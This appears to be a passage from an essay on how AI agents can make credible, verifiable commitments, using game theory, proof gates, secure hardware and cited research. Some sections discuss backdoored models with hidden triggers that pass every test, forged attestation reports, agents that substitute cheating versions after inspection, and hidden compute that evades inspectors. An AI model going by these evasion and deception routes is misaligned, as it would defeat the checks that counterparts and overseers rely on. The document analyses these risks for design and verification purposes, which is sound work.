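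|---|---|---|
| The code | The checker and its criterion | The representative |
| What the code controls | Everything the agent can do | The goods and actions in this deal |
| The past | Nothing has ever bypassed the gate | The agent made no earlier arrangements that could spoil the deal |

The first task is about equally hard for both. The second is harder for the gated agent, because a counterpart who wants assurance about all its actions must check every route through which it could act. The gated agent can have an advantage only in the third, and only if it has good evidence of its past.

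Good evidence starts with witnesses the counterpart trusts. The ballot box is convincing because rival parties watched the official seal it. If one party had sealed the box at its own office, an early date on the seal would reassure nobody else. The witnesses also have to know that nobody has tampered with the box since. For a gate, this means tracking every repair, software update and hardware change.

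A machine's early date can be useful evidence that it has no backdoor if its maker couldn't have known what it would be used for. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a device that could help two countries confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine. Each country might suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in the electronics, so the device uses the 6502, an old processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers never imagined it inspecting warheads, so they are unlikely to have planted a backdoor for that purpose.

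A gate built before anyone knew who the counterpart would be has a similar advantage, if it hasn't changed since. But an unconstrained agent could also build a representative today using an old chip or an old, widely tested checker, without having been bound for years.

Some invented figures show how a counterpart can have less reason to trust a gate as it ages. Suppose inspection gives the counterpart 95% confidence in either agent's code. There is a 10% chance that the selective agent made a hidden arrangement before it bound itself, so the counterpart can rely on it with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Reliable witnesses confirm that the gated agent started with no hidden arrangements, but each year there is a 2% chance that someone bypasses its gate without leaving a trace, so after *n* years the counterpart can rely on it with probability 0.95 × 0.98ⁿ.

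| Age of the gate | Probability that the counterpart can rely on the gated agent |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.93 |
| 5 years | 0.86 |
| 10 years | 0.78 |

The gated agent does better for about five years. After that, the selective agent does better, because the chance that someone has bypassed the gate grows over time. If nobody reliable witnessed the construction, the gated agent's builder might also have made hidden arrangements. If the chance of that were the same 10%, the gated agent would be less reliable than the selective agent from the first year.

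Old attestation reports may not help much. Someone who steals a signing key today can use it to forge a clean history for the gate. Independent parties could prevent this by recording each report when it arrives, but their records wouldn't expose a report that was already forged at the time. A representative that starts this afternoon and finishes tonight needs the hardware to be secure only for those hours.

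The unconstrained agent therefore has better evidence if it binds itself while the counterpart watches and the counterpart, like the family with the passport, supplies whatever the deal has to protect. The counterpart then doesn't have to rely on other witnesses. The gated agent has better evidence when earlier preparations could ruin the deal, trusted witnesses saw it being built, and someone has watched over the gate ever since. If there is time to build a machine together with the counterpart, the gated agent can do that too, and its old gate then adds evidence only about what happened before.

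New hardware might also give unconstrained agents evidence of their past. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a tamper-resistant component for AI chips that would let developers make guarantees about past and future work on those chips. An unconstrained agent could use such chips for years without a proof gate and later show that the chips had never done a particular kind of work. It could not use them to show what it had done on other machines.

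## What the unbound part of the agent can still do

Even if the hardware works and the counterpart has confirmed that an honest representative is running on it, the agent that sent the representative is still unbound. It may be running other programs, may have given the representative secret instructions, and may be able to reopen the deal after the counterpart has acted.

### A sincere negotiator with a dishonest owner

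When Nesov proposed that inscrutable AIs send negotiators to an arena, a critic replied that each AI would send a negotiator that didn't know its owner's real aims. The negotiator would get the best terms it could, and the owner would later break the deal. A landlord can do the same by sending a letting agent to promise tenants a long stay without telling her that he plans to sell the house in spring. The tenants can't discover the plan by questioning her, even if she answers honestly, because she doesn't know about it.

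The critic was considering powerful AIs that no court has authority over. Ten of them might join forces and promise never to betray each other. Nine might then agree to get rid of the tenth, whose goals differ most from theirs, and make the same promise again. Honest negotiators could have arranged each of these agreements.

Nesov had already conceded that his plan needs owners who respect the verdict. He answered that intelligent parties can learn whether a verdict will hold, as they learn other facts, and that all of them gain if it does. But the parcel exchange shows that a gain for everyone doesn't ensure that each owner will keep its word.

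### Why it is hard to show that nothing else is running

An agent needs evidence about only one machine to show that a program is running, but to show that it is running nothing else, it needs evidence about every machine it could be using.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes two tasks for countries that want to check each other's AI projects. If a rule requires a company to do certain work, inspectors only have to confirm that the company did what it declared. If a rule forbids certain work, they must also confirm that the declared computers did nothing else and that the company has no hidden ones. A cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations on declared computers and 40% on hidden ones, cheats will use hidden computers and inspectors will catch about 40% of violations.

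Accounting for a single data centre is already a large project. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps the original data, and inspectors can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and check it against the declared work. They don't have to check everything. If one record in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 3,200 will include at least one false record with probability

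1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96,

however many records there are. But the devices don't stop secret work inside the building. They are meant to stop its results from getting out over the cables. The design also assumes that someone is watching for other connections, and it doesn't deal with undeclared computers elsewhere.

Outsiders know much less about those. In September 2026, the public map in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Cloud companies can see more. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that detecting customers who split a large computation into pieces to avoid notice is probably practical.

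These efforts mostly concern very large computations, but a program that waits for a parcel to arrive and then steals it might run on a laptop. A counterpart in an ordinary deal can't expect to find every such program, so it has to arrange the deal to make them harmless.

### Secret contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in games where an owner hires a delegate to play in the owner's place. A contract sets the delegate's pay for each outcome. How far the contract commits the owner depends on who can read it and who can change it.

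Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that contracts known to everyone can turn any Pareto optimal outcome of a game into the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between delegates. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it doesn't depend on threats or promises that a player would abandon when the time came. In the parcel exchange, the outcome in which both traders send is Pareto optimal.

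Secret contracts achieve much less. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that with secret contracts a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes (those from which no player gains by switching alone) as it would without delegates. This holds when everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of managing a delegate, and that owner and delegate have the same preferences about income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms that an owner includes for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, may then also commit the delegate. An owner has fewer reasons to include such terms when the delegate is a program that needs no pay and bears no risk.

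The parcel exchange has only one Nash equilibrium outcome, in which both traders keep their parcels. So if Katz's conditions hold, sending a delegate with secret instructions is useless. An owner who told the delegate to send the parcel could always gain a point by secretly telling it to keep the parcel.

Secret contracts work better for threats. Suppose a counterpart has three gold coins and must offer the agent either one or two of them. The counterpart keeps the rest if the agent accepts, and neither gets anything if the agent refuses. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) analyse a game with these payoffs in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*.

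An agent that plays for itself will accept one coin, because one is better than none. The counterpart knows this, so it offers one. The agent would like the counterpart to believe that it will refuse one coin.

The unbound part of the agent can hire a delegate and publish a contract that pays the delegate a small fee only for refusing an offer of one coin or accepting an offer of two. If nobody can change the contract, the counterpart sees that offering one coin will get it nothing, so it offers two.

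Now suppose the contract is secret but still fixed, and the counterpart knows only that it faces a delegate. Offering two coins leaves the counterpart with one for certain, while offering one leaves it with two if the delegate is easygoing and none if the delegate is tough. So it should offer two if it thinks the delegate is more than 50% likely to be tough. In that case a tough delegate never has to refuse anything, and hiring one costs the agent only the fee. But if the counterpart expects the agent's side to accept one coin, it will offer one, and a tough delegate would refuse it and lose the agent that coin.

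Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, study a version with $6 to divide, a low offer of $1 and a high offer of $5. The counterpart will make the high offer only if it is at least 80% sure that the delegate is tough. Koçkesen and Ok argue that it has good reason to be, because hiring a delegate costs money and nobody would pay for one who accepts the offer they would have received anyway. When players reason this way, the owner always hires a tough delegate and receives the $5, provided the total cost is low enough.

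This reasoning doesn't extend to the parcel exchange. As Gerratana and Koçkesen explain, a contract can make a delegate act against the owner's interest only in situations that don't arise in equilibrium, such as an offer of one coin. A promise to send a parcel has to be kept every time the deal goes ahead, and each time the owner would do better by secretly giving different instructions. So an agent that keeps its instructions secret may be able to make a threat believable, but not a promise that it would gain by breaking.

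### Contracts that the owner can rewrite

Now suppose the owner and the delegate can change the contract after the counterpart has made its offer. The original contract would have the delegate refuse an offer of one coin, but the owner and the delegate would both rather cancel the contract, accept the coin and share its value. The counterpart foresees this and offers one coin, even if the original contract was published.

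Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, state the general result that contracts with delegates have no strategic effect if nothing prevents the parties from rewriting them. Courts rarely interfere when both parties agree to replace a contract, as Dewatripont and Maskin note in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*.

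It can be a problem if the owner learns only whether the delegate accepted, not what the counterpart offered. Suppose the delegate keeps any coins it receives, but owes the owner the value of two coins if it accepts and half a coin if it refuses. Its gains and losses are as follows.

| Offer | If the delegate accepts | If the delegate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 2 − 2 = 0 | −0.5 |
| One coin | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.5 |

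So the delegate accepts two coins and refuses one. If the counterpart offers only one, the delegate would like to explain this to the owner and ask to pay less for accepting. But the owner can't tell this request from one made by a delegate who was offered two coins and wants to keep more of the money. A delegate offered one coin could pay at most 1.5, and an owner who believes the offer was two expects to receive 2. The owner therefore refuses the request, the contract stays in force, and the counterpart offers two coins.

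In a similar game, the owner's ignorance doesn't help. Suppose two companies must each choose one of two plug designs, and the counterpart chooses first. If both choose the same plug, the company that prefers it gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If they choose differently, both get 0. The agent would like a delegate who always insists on the plug the agent prefers. For the agent to have such a delegate and still collect the full 2 points, the contract must charge the delegate 2 for choosing the agent's plug and at least 3 for choosing the counterpart's.

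If the counterpart has chosen its own plug, the delegate will lose 2 points by insisting on the agent's. It can instead offer the owner 2.5 points, whichever plug the delegate chooses. The owner expected only 2, so it accepts without needing to know what the counterpart did. The delegate then chooses the counterpart's plug and loses only 1.5. The counterpart foresees this, so the contract does not commit the agent.

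| Delegate's contract in the coin game | Coins the counterpart offers |
|---|---|
| No delegate | One |
| Public and fixed | Two |
| Secret and fixed | One or two, depending on what it expects |
| Open to rewriting, and the owner knows the offer | One |
| Open to rewriting, and the owner doesn't know the offer | Two is possible |

Private information can also preserve some commitment. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies owners who announce contracts publicly and can then rewrite them in secret. Their delegates know things about themselves that the owners don't. Whether the announcements have any effect depends on how each side's actions affect the other's payoffs and best responses.

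An AI agent that sends a program to negotiate can usually read everything the program sees, so the contract can't rely on the agent's ignorance. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which tests AI representatives for loyalty to the people they act for, describes a typical arrangement. The owner gives the representative a private briefing with facts, limits and instructions, which the other side never sees and the owner can revise during the negotiation. This amounts to a secret contract that the owner can rewrite at any time, so the other side should trust the representative no more than it trusts the owner.

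Escrowed code on secure hardware is more like a public, fixed contract, because the counterpart can read it and the owner can't change it. It lets the agent make promises as well as threats, but only about what the code controls.

### Hidden behaviour in supplied code

Reading a module doesn't help a counterpart that can't understand it. If the module is a trained AI model, its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A stronger party could supply one that behaves well in every test but differently when it receives a signal only the supplier knows.

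Whether a checker can discover the signal depends partly on how the supplier put it there. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies hidden rules that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Because the model learns such a rule from those examples, a checker with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the supplier used can learn it too by repeating the training. The supplier therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the checker to learn.

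This offers limited reassurance because the checker needs examples of the hidden behaviour, which the supplier can make very rare. Kaneko also notes that the result doesn't cover suppliers who set the model's numbers directly, which earlier work has shown can make a hidden rule impossible to recover. When a more capable party supplies a large model, a check that finds no problems is weak evidence that the model has none.

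The counterpart can insist on a module short enough for a proof that covers everything it might do. Alternatively, it can put a large module behind a proof gate, which blocks any action that fails the criterion, regardless of what is hidden in the module.

A gate doesn't help if the criterion relies on the supplied model. For example, if the travel agency had supplied the model that rated the hotels, it could have trained the model to rate highly any hotel whose photos contained a particular vase. The agent could then have booked the Belvedere with a valid proof. The two sides should therefore get such a model from someone with no stake in the deal, or build it together so that each can reject parts it doesn't understand.

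### Handing over the resources

An owner's later intentions matter less if it no longer has the means to act on them. This is why the Airlock held the family's passport, and why the AIs in Dai's proposal transferred all their resources to the machine they had built together.

For many deals, handing over the goods is enough. If the agent could still do harm afterwards, it can also leave a deposit, which it loses if it breaks its promise. The counterpart must be able to verify the deposit. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with a model of borrowing. A borrower offers an interest rate, and an investor decides how much to lend. If the borrower doesn't repay, a court gives the investor the borrower's property instead.

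When the investor knows that the property is worth 0.75, the borrower can credibly offer 50% interest, and the investor lends 0.5. When he knows that it is worth only 0.3125, she can credibly offer no more than 25%, and he lends 0.25. Li proves that if only the borrower knows which of these values is right, both kinds of borrower get the poorer one's terms, under a standard restriction on what the investor may infer from an unexpected offer. If the richer borrower could get better terms by offering 50%, the poorer one would make the same offer and then fail to repay.

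An unconstrained agent that doesn't plan to cheat, but can't show this, is in the same position as the richer borrower. A cautious counterpart will allow for the possibility that it is facing the agent most tempted to cheat, and will offer only terms that suit that case. The agent can improve those terms by depositing a known sum that can be seized under the contract.

The deposit must be large enough to outweigh the temptation. If the agent would gain *g* by breaking its promise, and the counterpart would find out with probability *d*, the deposit *F* must satisfy

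*d* × *F* ≥ *g*.

Suppose an agent that delivers a florist's orders promises not to sell her customer list, though selling it would earn the agent 30 points. If she would discover the sale half the time, a deposit of 60 points is enough. If she would discover it only one time in ten, the agent needs to deposit 300 points, which may be more than it has. The deposit also has to stay in place for as long as the promise matters. If the agent could have earned 5% a year on 60 points, it gives up 30 points over a ten-year promise, even if it keeps its word.

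Handing things over also fails when the owner can keep a copy. An agent that hands over a customer list, or the trained model that makes it capable, may still have a copy afterward. Even the AIs in Dai's proposal, which shut down after transferring everything, would have to show that they had left no copies of themselves running elsewhere.

### Promises never to attack

Suppose two rival AIs want to promise never to attack each other. They have no single item to hand over to a machine, and any part of either AI could break the promise at any time, using resources that had nothing to do with the deal. A representative could agree to the terms, but it wouldn't control the other parts or their resources. Promises never to build a certain weapon, or to keep a secret forever, raise the same problem.

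An unconstrained agent could make such a promise verifiable only by restricting everything it does, for instance with a permanent proof gate that blocks attacks. It would then lose most of the benefit of binding itself selectively. In the earlier calculation, a gate reduced the agent's payoff by half a point per encounter. At that rate, 2,000 encounters would cancel the gain from a peace worth 1,000 points, and any further encounters would leave the agent worse off than if it had never made the promise.

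An agent whose gate has blocked attacks since it was built has already given up that freedom. It can also offer evidence that it didn't prepare an attack before making the promise, which an agent with a new gate can't. But its designer had to define an attack formally, and the definition might not include buying all the chips a rival needs or publishing a flaw in the rival's software.

The gate also doesn't restrict other agents that the same owner runs elsewhere. A gate on the declared computers might help inspectors catch 99% of violations there instead of 95%, but a cheat would still use hidden computers. A gate over the whole agent therefore protects the counterpart against attacks by that agent better than a representative does, but it doesn't protect against agents the counterpart doesn't know about.

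The two AIs could instead limit the means of attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors can enforce a cap on the number of AI chips each side owns without checking what the chips do. They only need to ensure that nobody has a large hidden cluster. If a serious attack needed more chips than the cap allowed, both sides would be safer whether or not either had a gate. But chips and algorithms keep improving, so the same number of chips will eventually support a more dangerous attack. A fixed cap can therefore support a promise not to attack for some years, but not a permanent one.

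## How much doubt a commitment survives

A counterpart can never be completely sure that an agent is bound, because someone may have forged the attestation report or the counterpart may have misread the code. If the counterpart is 99% sure, the agent can still get much less than 99% of the benefit that certainty would bring, because what the counterpart believes also depends on what it expects the agent to choose. The earlier comparison of proof-gated and selective agents left out this dependence by treating b_g and b_s, the probabilities that counterparts believe each agent, as fixed numbers.

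### How a small error can undo a commitment

A player can often gain by committing to an action first and letting the other player respond. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this advantage disappears if the second player observes the first move with even a slight error. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, uses a computer to work through Bagwell's example. The payoffs in the example could describe two bakeries in a small town. The first decides whether to bake a large batch or an ordinary one, and the second decides whether to hold back or bake as usual. Each cell lists the first bakery's payoff first.

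| | Second holds back | Second bakes as usual |
|---|---|---|
| First bakes a large batch | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| First bakes an ordinary batch | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the second bakery does, the first gets 1 point more from an ordinary batch than from a large one. If they choose at the same time, both bake their usual amounts and get 4 points each. If the second bakery can see the first one's batch before deciding, it will hold back after a large batch, because that gets it 2 points instead of 1, and bake as usual after an ordinary one, because that gets it 4 instead of 3. The first bakery now gets 5 points from a large batch and 4 from an ordinary one, so it bakes the large batch.

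Now suppose the second bakery relies on a neighbour who reports the batch size correctly 99% of the time. If the second bakery is certain that the first will bake a large batch, it will treat a report of an ordinary batch as one of the neighbour's mistakes. So it will hold back no matter what the neighbour reports. But then the first bakery can bake an ordinary batch and get 6. The commitment stops working because the second bakery can't reasonably remain certain of a large batch.

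In the only pure-strategy equilibrium (one where nobody randomises), both bakeries bake their usual amounts and get 4 each. This holds even if the neighbour makes only one mistake in a million reports.

The parcel exchange has the same problem. Suppose an agent can escrow either an honest representative, which sends the agent's parcel if the counterpart sends its own, or a cheating one, which always keeps it. The counterpart receives a report of which one the agent chose, and the report is right 99% of the time. If the counterpart is certain that the agent chose the honest representative, it will treat a bad report as an error and send its parcel anyway. The agent can then escrow the cheating one and get 3 points instead of 2. Both traders keep their parcels in the only pure-strategy equilibrium.

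### Committing 99 times in 100

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. They show that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium (one in which players randomise) that is close to full commitment when the error is small.

In the bakery example, the first bakery bakes a large batch 99% of the time. The neighbour might report an ordinary batch wrongly, when the batch is large (probability 0.99 × 0.01), or correctly, when it is ordinary (probability 0.01 × 0.99). These probabilities are equal, so after such a report the second bakery thinks each size equally likely. Holding back gains it 1 point if the batch is large and loses it 1 if the batch is ordinary, so on average it does equally well whether or not it holds back.

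Suppose it holds back with probability *y* after a report of an ordinary batch, and always holds back after a report of a large one. The first bakery's average payoffs are

large batch: 3 + 2 × (0.99 + 0.01*y*)

ordinary batch: 4 + 2 × (0.01 + 0.99*y*).

These are equal when *y* is 0.96/1.96, or about 0.49. The first bakery then earns the same on average whichever batch it bakes, so neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The first bakery's average payoff is about 4.99, almost the full 5.

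The same calculation gives the results for less accurate reports.

| Accuracy of the report | Chance of a large batch | Chance that the second holds back after a report of an ordinary batch | First bakery's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |
| 75% | Up to 75% | 0% | 4.50 |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |

The value of commitment falls slowly at first, then suddenly disappears. Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium exists only when the report is right at least three quarters of the time, or wrong at least three quarters of the time, since a reliably wrong report is just as informative.

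In a similar equilibrium of the parcel exchange, the agent sends an honest representative 99% of the time and earns about 1.995 points on average, compared with 2 if the counterpart could be certain. This equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least two thirds of the time.

However, the bad equilibrium also exists. With 99% accuracy, the bakery game has three equilibria. The first bakery never commits in one, commits 1% of the time in another, and is close to full commitment in the third. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria selects the third. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, call this theory unusual because it selects an equilibrium in which players are indifferent between their options instead of one in which each player would definitely lose by switching.

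Learning doesn't reliably lead to commitment either. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied populations whose members gradually adopt strategies that do better. Only one of the processes they analysed always led to commitment when there was noise, and it required players to know an unrealistic amount. In another, where players rarely experiment, commitment eventually disappears if the population is larger than 1 divided by the error rate, which is 100 players at an error rate of 1%.

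The mixed equilibrium can also fail when somebody else influences the cost of committing. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) shows that when leaders must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price, mixed equilibria can't come close to the outcome with perfect observation. The first bakery randomises only because its two options are worth the same to it, and a flour merchant could make one option better with a tiny change in price. An agent that has to rent attested hardware to bind itself may face a similar problem.

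### Why some doubt about the agent helps

Bagwell's argument assumes the counterpart is certain what the agent will choose. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that people are almost never this certain about someone they haven't observed. If the counterpart has some doubt about the agent, a report is worth reading, and if the counterpart will act on the report, the agent has a reason to make sure it's good.

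Suppose 2 agents in 100 always cheat, perhaps because they can't bind themselves, and the other 98 send honest representatives. The counterpart can tell them apart only by a report that is right 99% of the time. The probability that an agent is honest and gets a bad report is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, and the probability that it is a cheat and gets a bad report is 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198. An agent with a bad report is therefore about twice as likely to be a cheat as to be honest, so the counterpart keeps its parcel. It sends the parcel if the report is good.

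An agent that can choose now averages 1.99 points with an honest representative and 1.02 with a cheating one, so it always chooses honesty, and nobody has to randomise. This works when the share of unavoidable cheats exceeds the report's error rate, but cheats aren't so common that even a good report fails to reassure the counterpart. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a more general result of this kind by the economist Giovanni Maggi, in which the first mover's private information restores the value of commitment.

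So a selective agent may be better off among counterparts with ordinary suspicions than among those who are sure it will behave well. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 agents were cheats, which is more than enough for a counterpart to take a 99% accurate report seriously.

The kind of error also matters, because Bagwell's argument requires that an honest commitment sometimes produces a bad report. If honest representatives never failed the check, a bad report would prove that the agent was cheating, and the counterpart would keep its parcel however much it had trusted the agent beforehand. The only remaining error would be a cheating representative passing the check. If that happens with probability *f*, a cheating representative earns the agent 1 + 2*f* points on average, while an honest one earns 2, so honesty is better for the agent as long as *f* is less than one half.

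An agent that intends to cheat will try to forge a report, though, so *f* may be much higher than the rate of accidental mistakes. This is the more serious of the two errors when the agent controls the hardware, given the four broken attestation systems described earlier. If forgeries succeed more than half the time, a counterpart who relies on the check gives the agent a reason to cheat.

### When checking takes effort

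A counterpart may have to spend time or money to check a commitment. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a game by the economist Felix Várdy in which the second player can pay to see the first player's move perfectly and otherwise sees nothing. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, the second player knows what the first will do, so it won't pay even a tiny amount to look. The first player then has no reason to commit.

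Randomising helps here too. Suppose the second bakery can give up 0.02 points to see the first bakery's batch. The first bakery bakes an ordinary batch 2% of the time, and looking saves the second bakery 1 point in those cases. That averages 0.02 points, exactly what it gives up to look. The second bakery looks half the time and otherwise holds back. A large batch then always brings the first bakery 5 points, and an ordinary one brings 4 or 6 with equal chance, which also averages 5. In this equilibrium the first bakery keeps the whole value of its commitment.

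This solution may not be available when the first player has more than a few options. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if looking at the first move has a small cost, both players get the same payoffs as if the move were invisible. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that players in these games can choose any amount within a range, and that under certain conditions such games have no mixed equilibria. An agent that decides how much of a shipment to deliver, not just whether to deliver it, would be closer to this case. Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes.

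A trading partner can also remedy this by binding its program to inspect the report before every exchange and send the parcel only if the report is good. The agent then averages 1.99 points for honesty and 1.02 for cheating, even if everyone expects it to be honest. The counterpart averages 1.99 points instead of the 1 it would get without a deal, so it should be willing to adopt such a rule if checking takes little effort. Bagwell's example is a harder case than trade because the second bakery would not adopt such a rule. It gets 2 points when the first bakery commits and 4 when it doesn't.

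The agent has to believe the counterpart follows the rule, but it doesn't have to be certain. Suppose it thinks the counterpart follows the rule with probability *r* and otherwise sends its parcel without looking. If the agent cheats, it gains 1 point when the counterpart doesn't look and loses an average of 0.97 points when the counterpart does, so honesty is better when *r* is above about 51%.

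In other cases the agent doesn't know whether the counterpart can look. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse two firms that compete for customers. The first firm gets 7 points if it produces a large amount and the second responds by producing less, and 6 if both produce the ordinary amount. With probability *p*, the second firm sees exactly what the first has done, and otherwise it sees nothing. The first firm commits to the large amount when *p* is at least three quarters and never does so when *p* is below two thirds. Between those values it randomises, and its average payoff rises steadily from 6 to 7 as *p* increases. An agent that publishes its representative's code might therefore gain nothing if a third of its counterparts can't read it.

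### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with students in Berlin, who never played the same opponent twice. Their game had the same structure as the bakery example. Leaders earned 4.80 German marks if they committed and the follower went along, and 3.20 if neither did. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope. Each player then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn, and the draws determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside of the envelope. Followers saw only the outside until they had chosen.

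| Accuracy of the signal | Rounds | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Commitment became more common with experience in every group that had noise. With 99% accuracy, leaders earned an average of 4.56 marks in the last round, well above the 3.20 that Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium predicts. Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the group without noise got bored and switched for variety.

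Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's actual choice. In the games with noise, they went against a signal of commitment only 16 times out of 212. Leaders learned this, which made committing worthwhile. The leaders' choices in the final rounds were also consistent with the mixed equilibrium, but too few followers received the other signal to tell whether followers randomised as the theory requires.

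For a deal between strangers, the first round may be the better guide, because neither side has had a chance to learn how the other responds. When the signal was wrong 10% of the time, fewer than a third of leaders across the two sessions committed in the first round, compared with three quarters when the signal was always right. The errors were also accidental, and leaders could not influence them. Followers who knew that leaders could tamper with the envelopes might have trusted the signal less.

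Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also summarise a laboratory study by Morgan and Várdy in which followers had to pay to see the leader's move. Commitment kept its value when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high. A selective agent therefore has good reason to make its representative easy to check, even if counterparts could in theory manage a harder check.

### Programs that know only part of the truth

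The program games described earlier let each program read all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied games in which programs learn less. Each program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It works out which of them it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold that Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that the opponent is a program it would cooperate with.

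Under these conditions, even a version of DupocBot can lose to a cheat. It still looks for proofs that the programs on its list will cooperate, and the proofs it finds are correct, but its actual opponent may be a program on the list that those proofs don't cover.

Duclaux and colleagues gave their eight programs two kinds of partial information about their opponents. One kind made programs harder to tell apart if they behaved alike against most opponents, and the other if their code looked alike. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. They increased it in steps of 0.01, and at each step they worked out the equilibria and reran their population simulations.

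Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs with a caution of 0.8 received information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

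Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges they cycled without settling. These results depend on assuming one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths mentioned earlier. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

The amount of information a counterpart has matters less than whether that information would reveal cheating. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side learns, the pure-strategy outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything about the other's program. Suppose a counterpart tests a representative on 1,000 sample exchanges, but never on the kind of exchange that will take place. The counterpart learns a lot about the representative, but the agent can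 still substitute a version that passes every test and then keeps the parcel in the real exchange.

These simulations don't contradict Bagwell, because they involve a different kind of doubt. The programs' information about each other is incomplete but never wrong by accident, so the same program always looks the same to its opponent. The programs also respond to this information by a fixed rule, instead of assuming that the opponent must be honest and dismissing any evidence against it as a mistake. In this respect they resemble a counterpart that has bound itself to act on the report.

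### Whether a built-in gate avoids the problem

The bakery's commitment unravels because the bakery can still choose an ordinary batch once its rival is sure of a large one. A proof-gated agent has no such choice if its gate really forbids cheating, so it can't take advantage of a counterpart who has stopped paying attention to reports.

The counterpart's belief about what kind of agent it is facing then does most of the work. Suppose only 5 agents in 100 have a gate that forces them to honour the exchange, and the counterpart expects all the others to cheat. A good report that is right 99% of the time raises the probability that the agent is bound from 5% to

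(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%.

The counterpart needs only 50% to make sending worthwhile, so it sends. A good report is enough for it to send as long as more than 1 agent in 100 is gated.

But unconstrained agents benefit from this too, even though the gated agents bear the burden of their gates. Once the counterpart sends its parcel after any good report and keeps it after any bad one, an unconstrained agent does better with an honest representative than with a cheating one. The equilibrium in which nobody trusts anybody disappears, leaving the one in which 99% of all agents honour the exchange. A few agents that can't cheat therefore make other agents' commitments believable, as long as the same kind of report covers both.

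But a designer chose to bind each gated agent, and Bagwell's argument may apply to that choice. Adolph and Wolfstetter examined a similar question about a chain store that faces a possible rival in one town after another. A price war would hurt the chain as well as the rival. In the last town the chain has nobody left to scare off, so it won't fight, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town. To explain why real chains might deter rivals, economists had assumed a small chance that the chain is predisposed to fight, which is enough to keep rivals out of all but the last few towns.

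Adolph and Wolfstetter replaced this predisposition with a choice. In their version, there is a small chance that the chain can bind itself to a plan for every town, and rivals see the plan with a slight error. Rivals then enter every town and the chain never fights.

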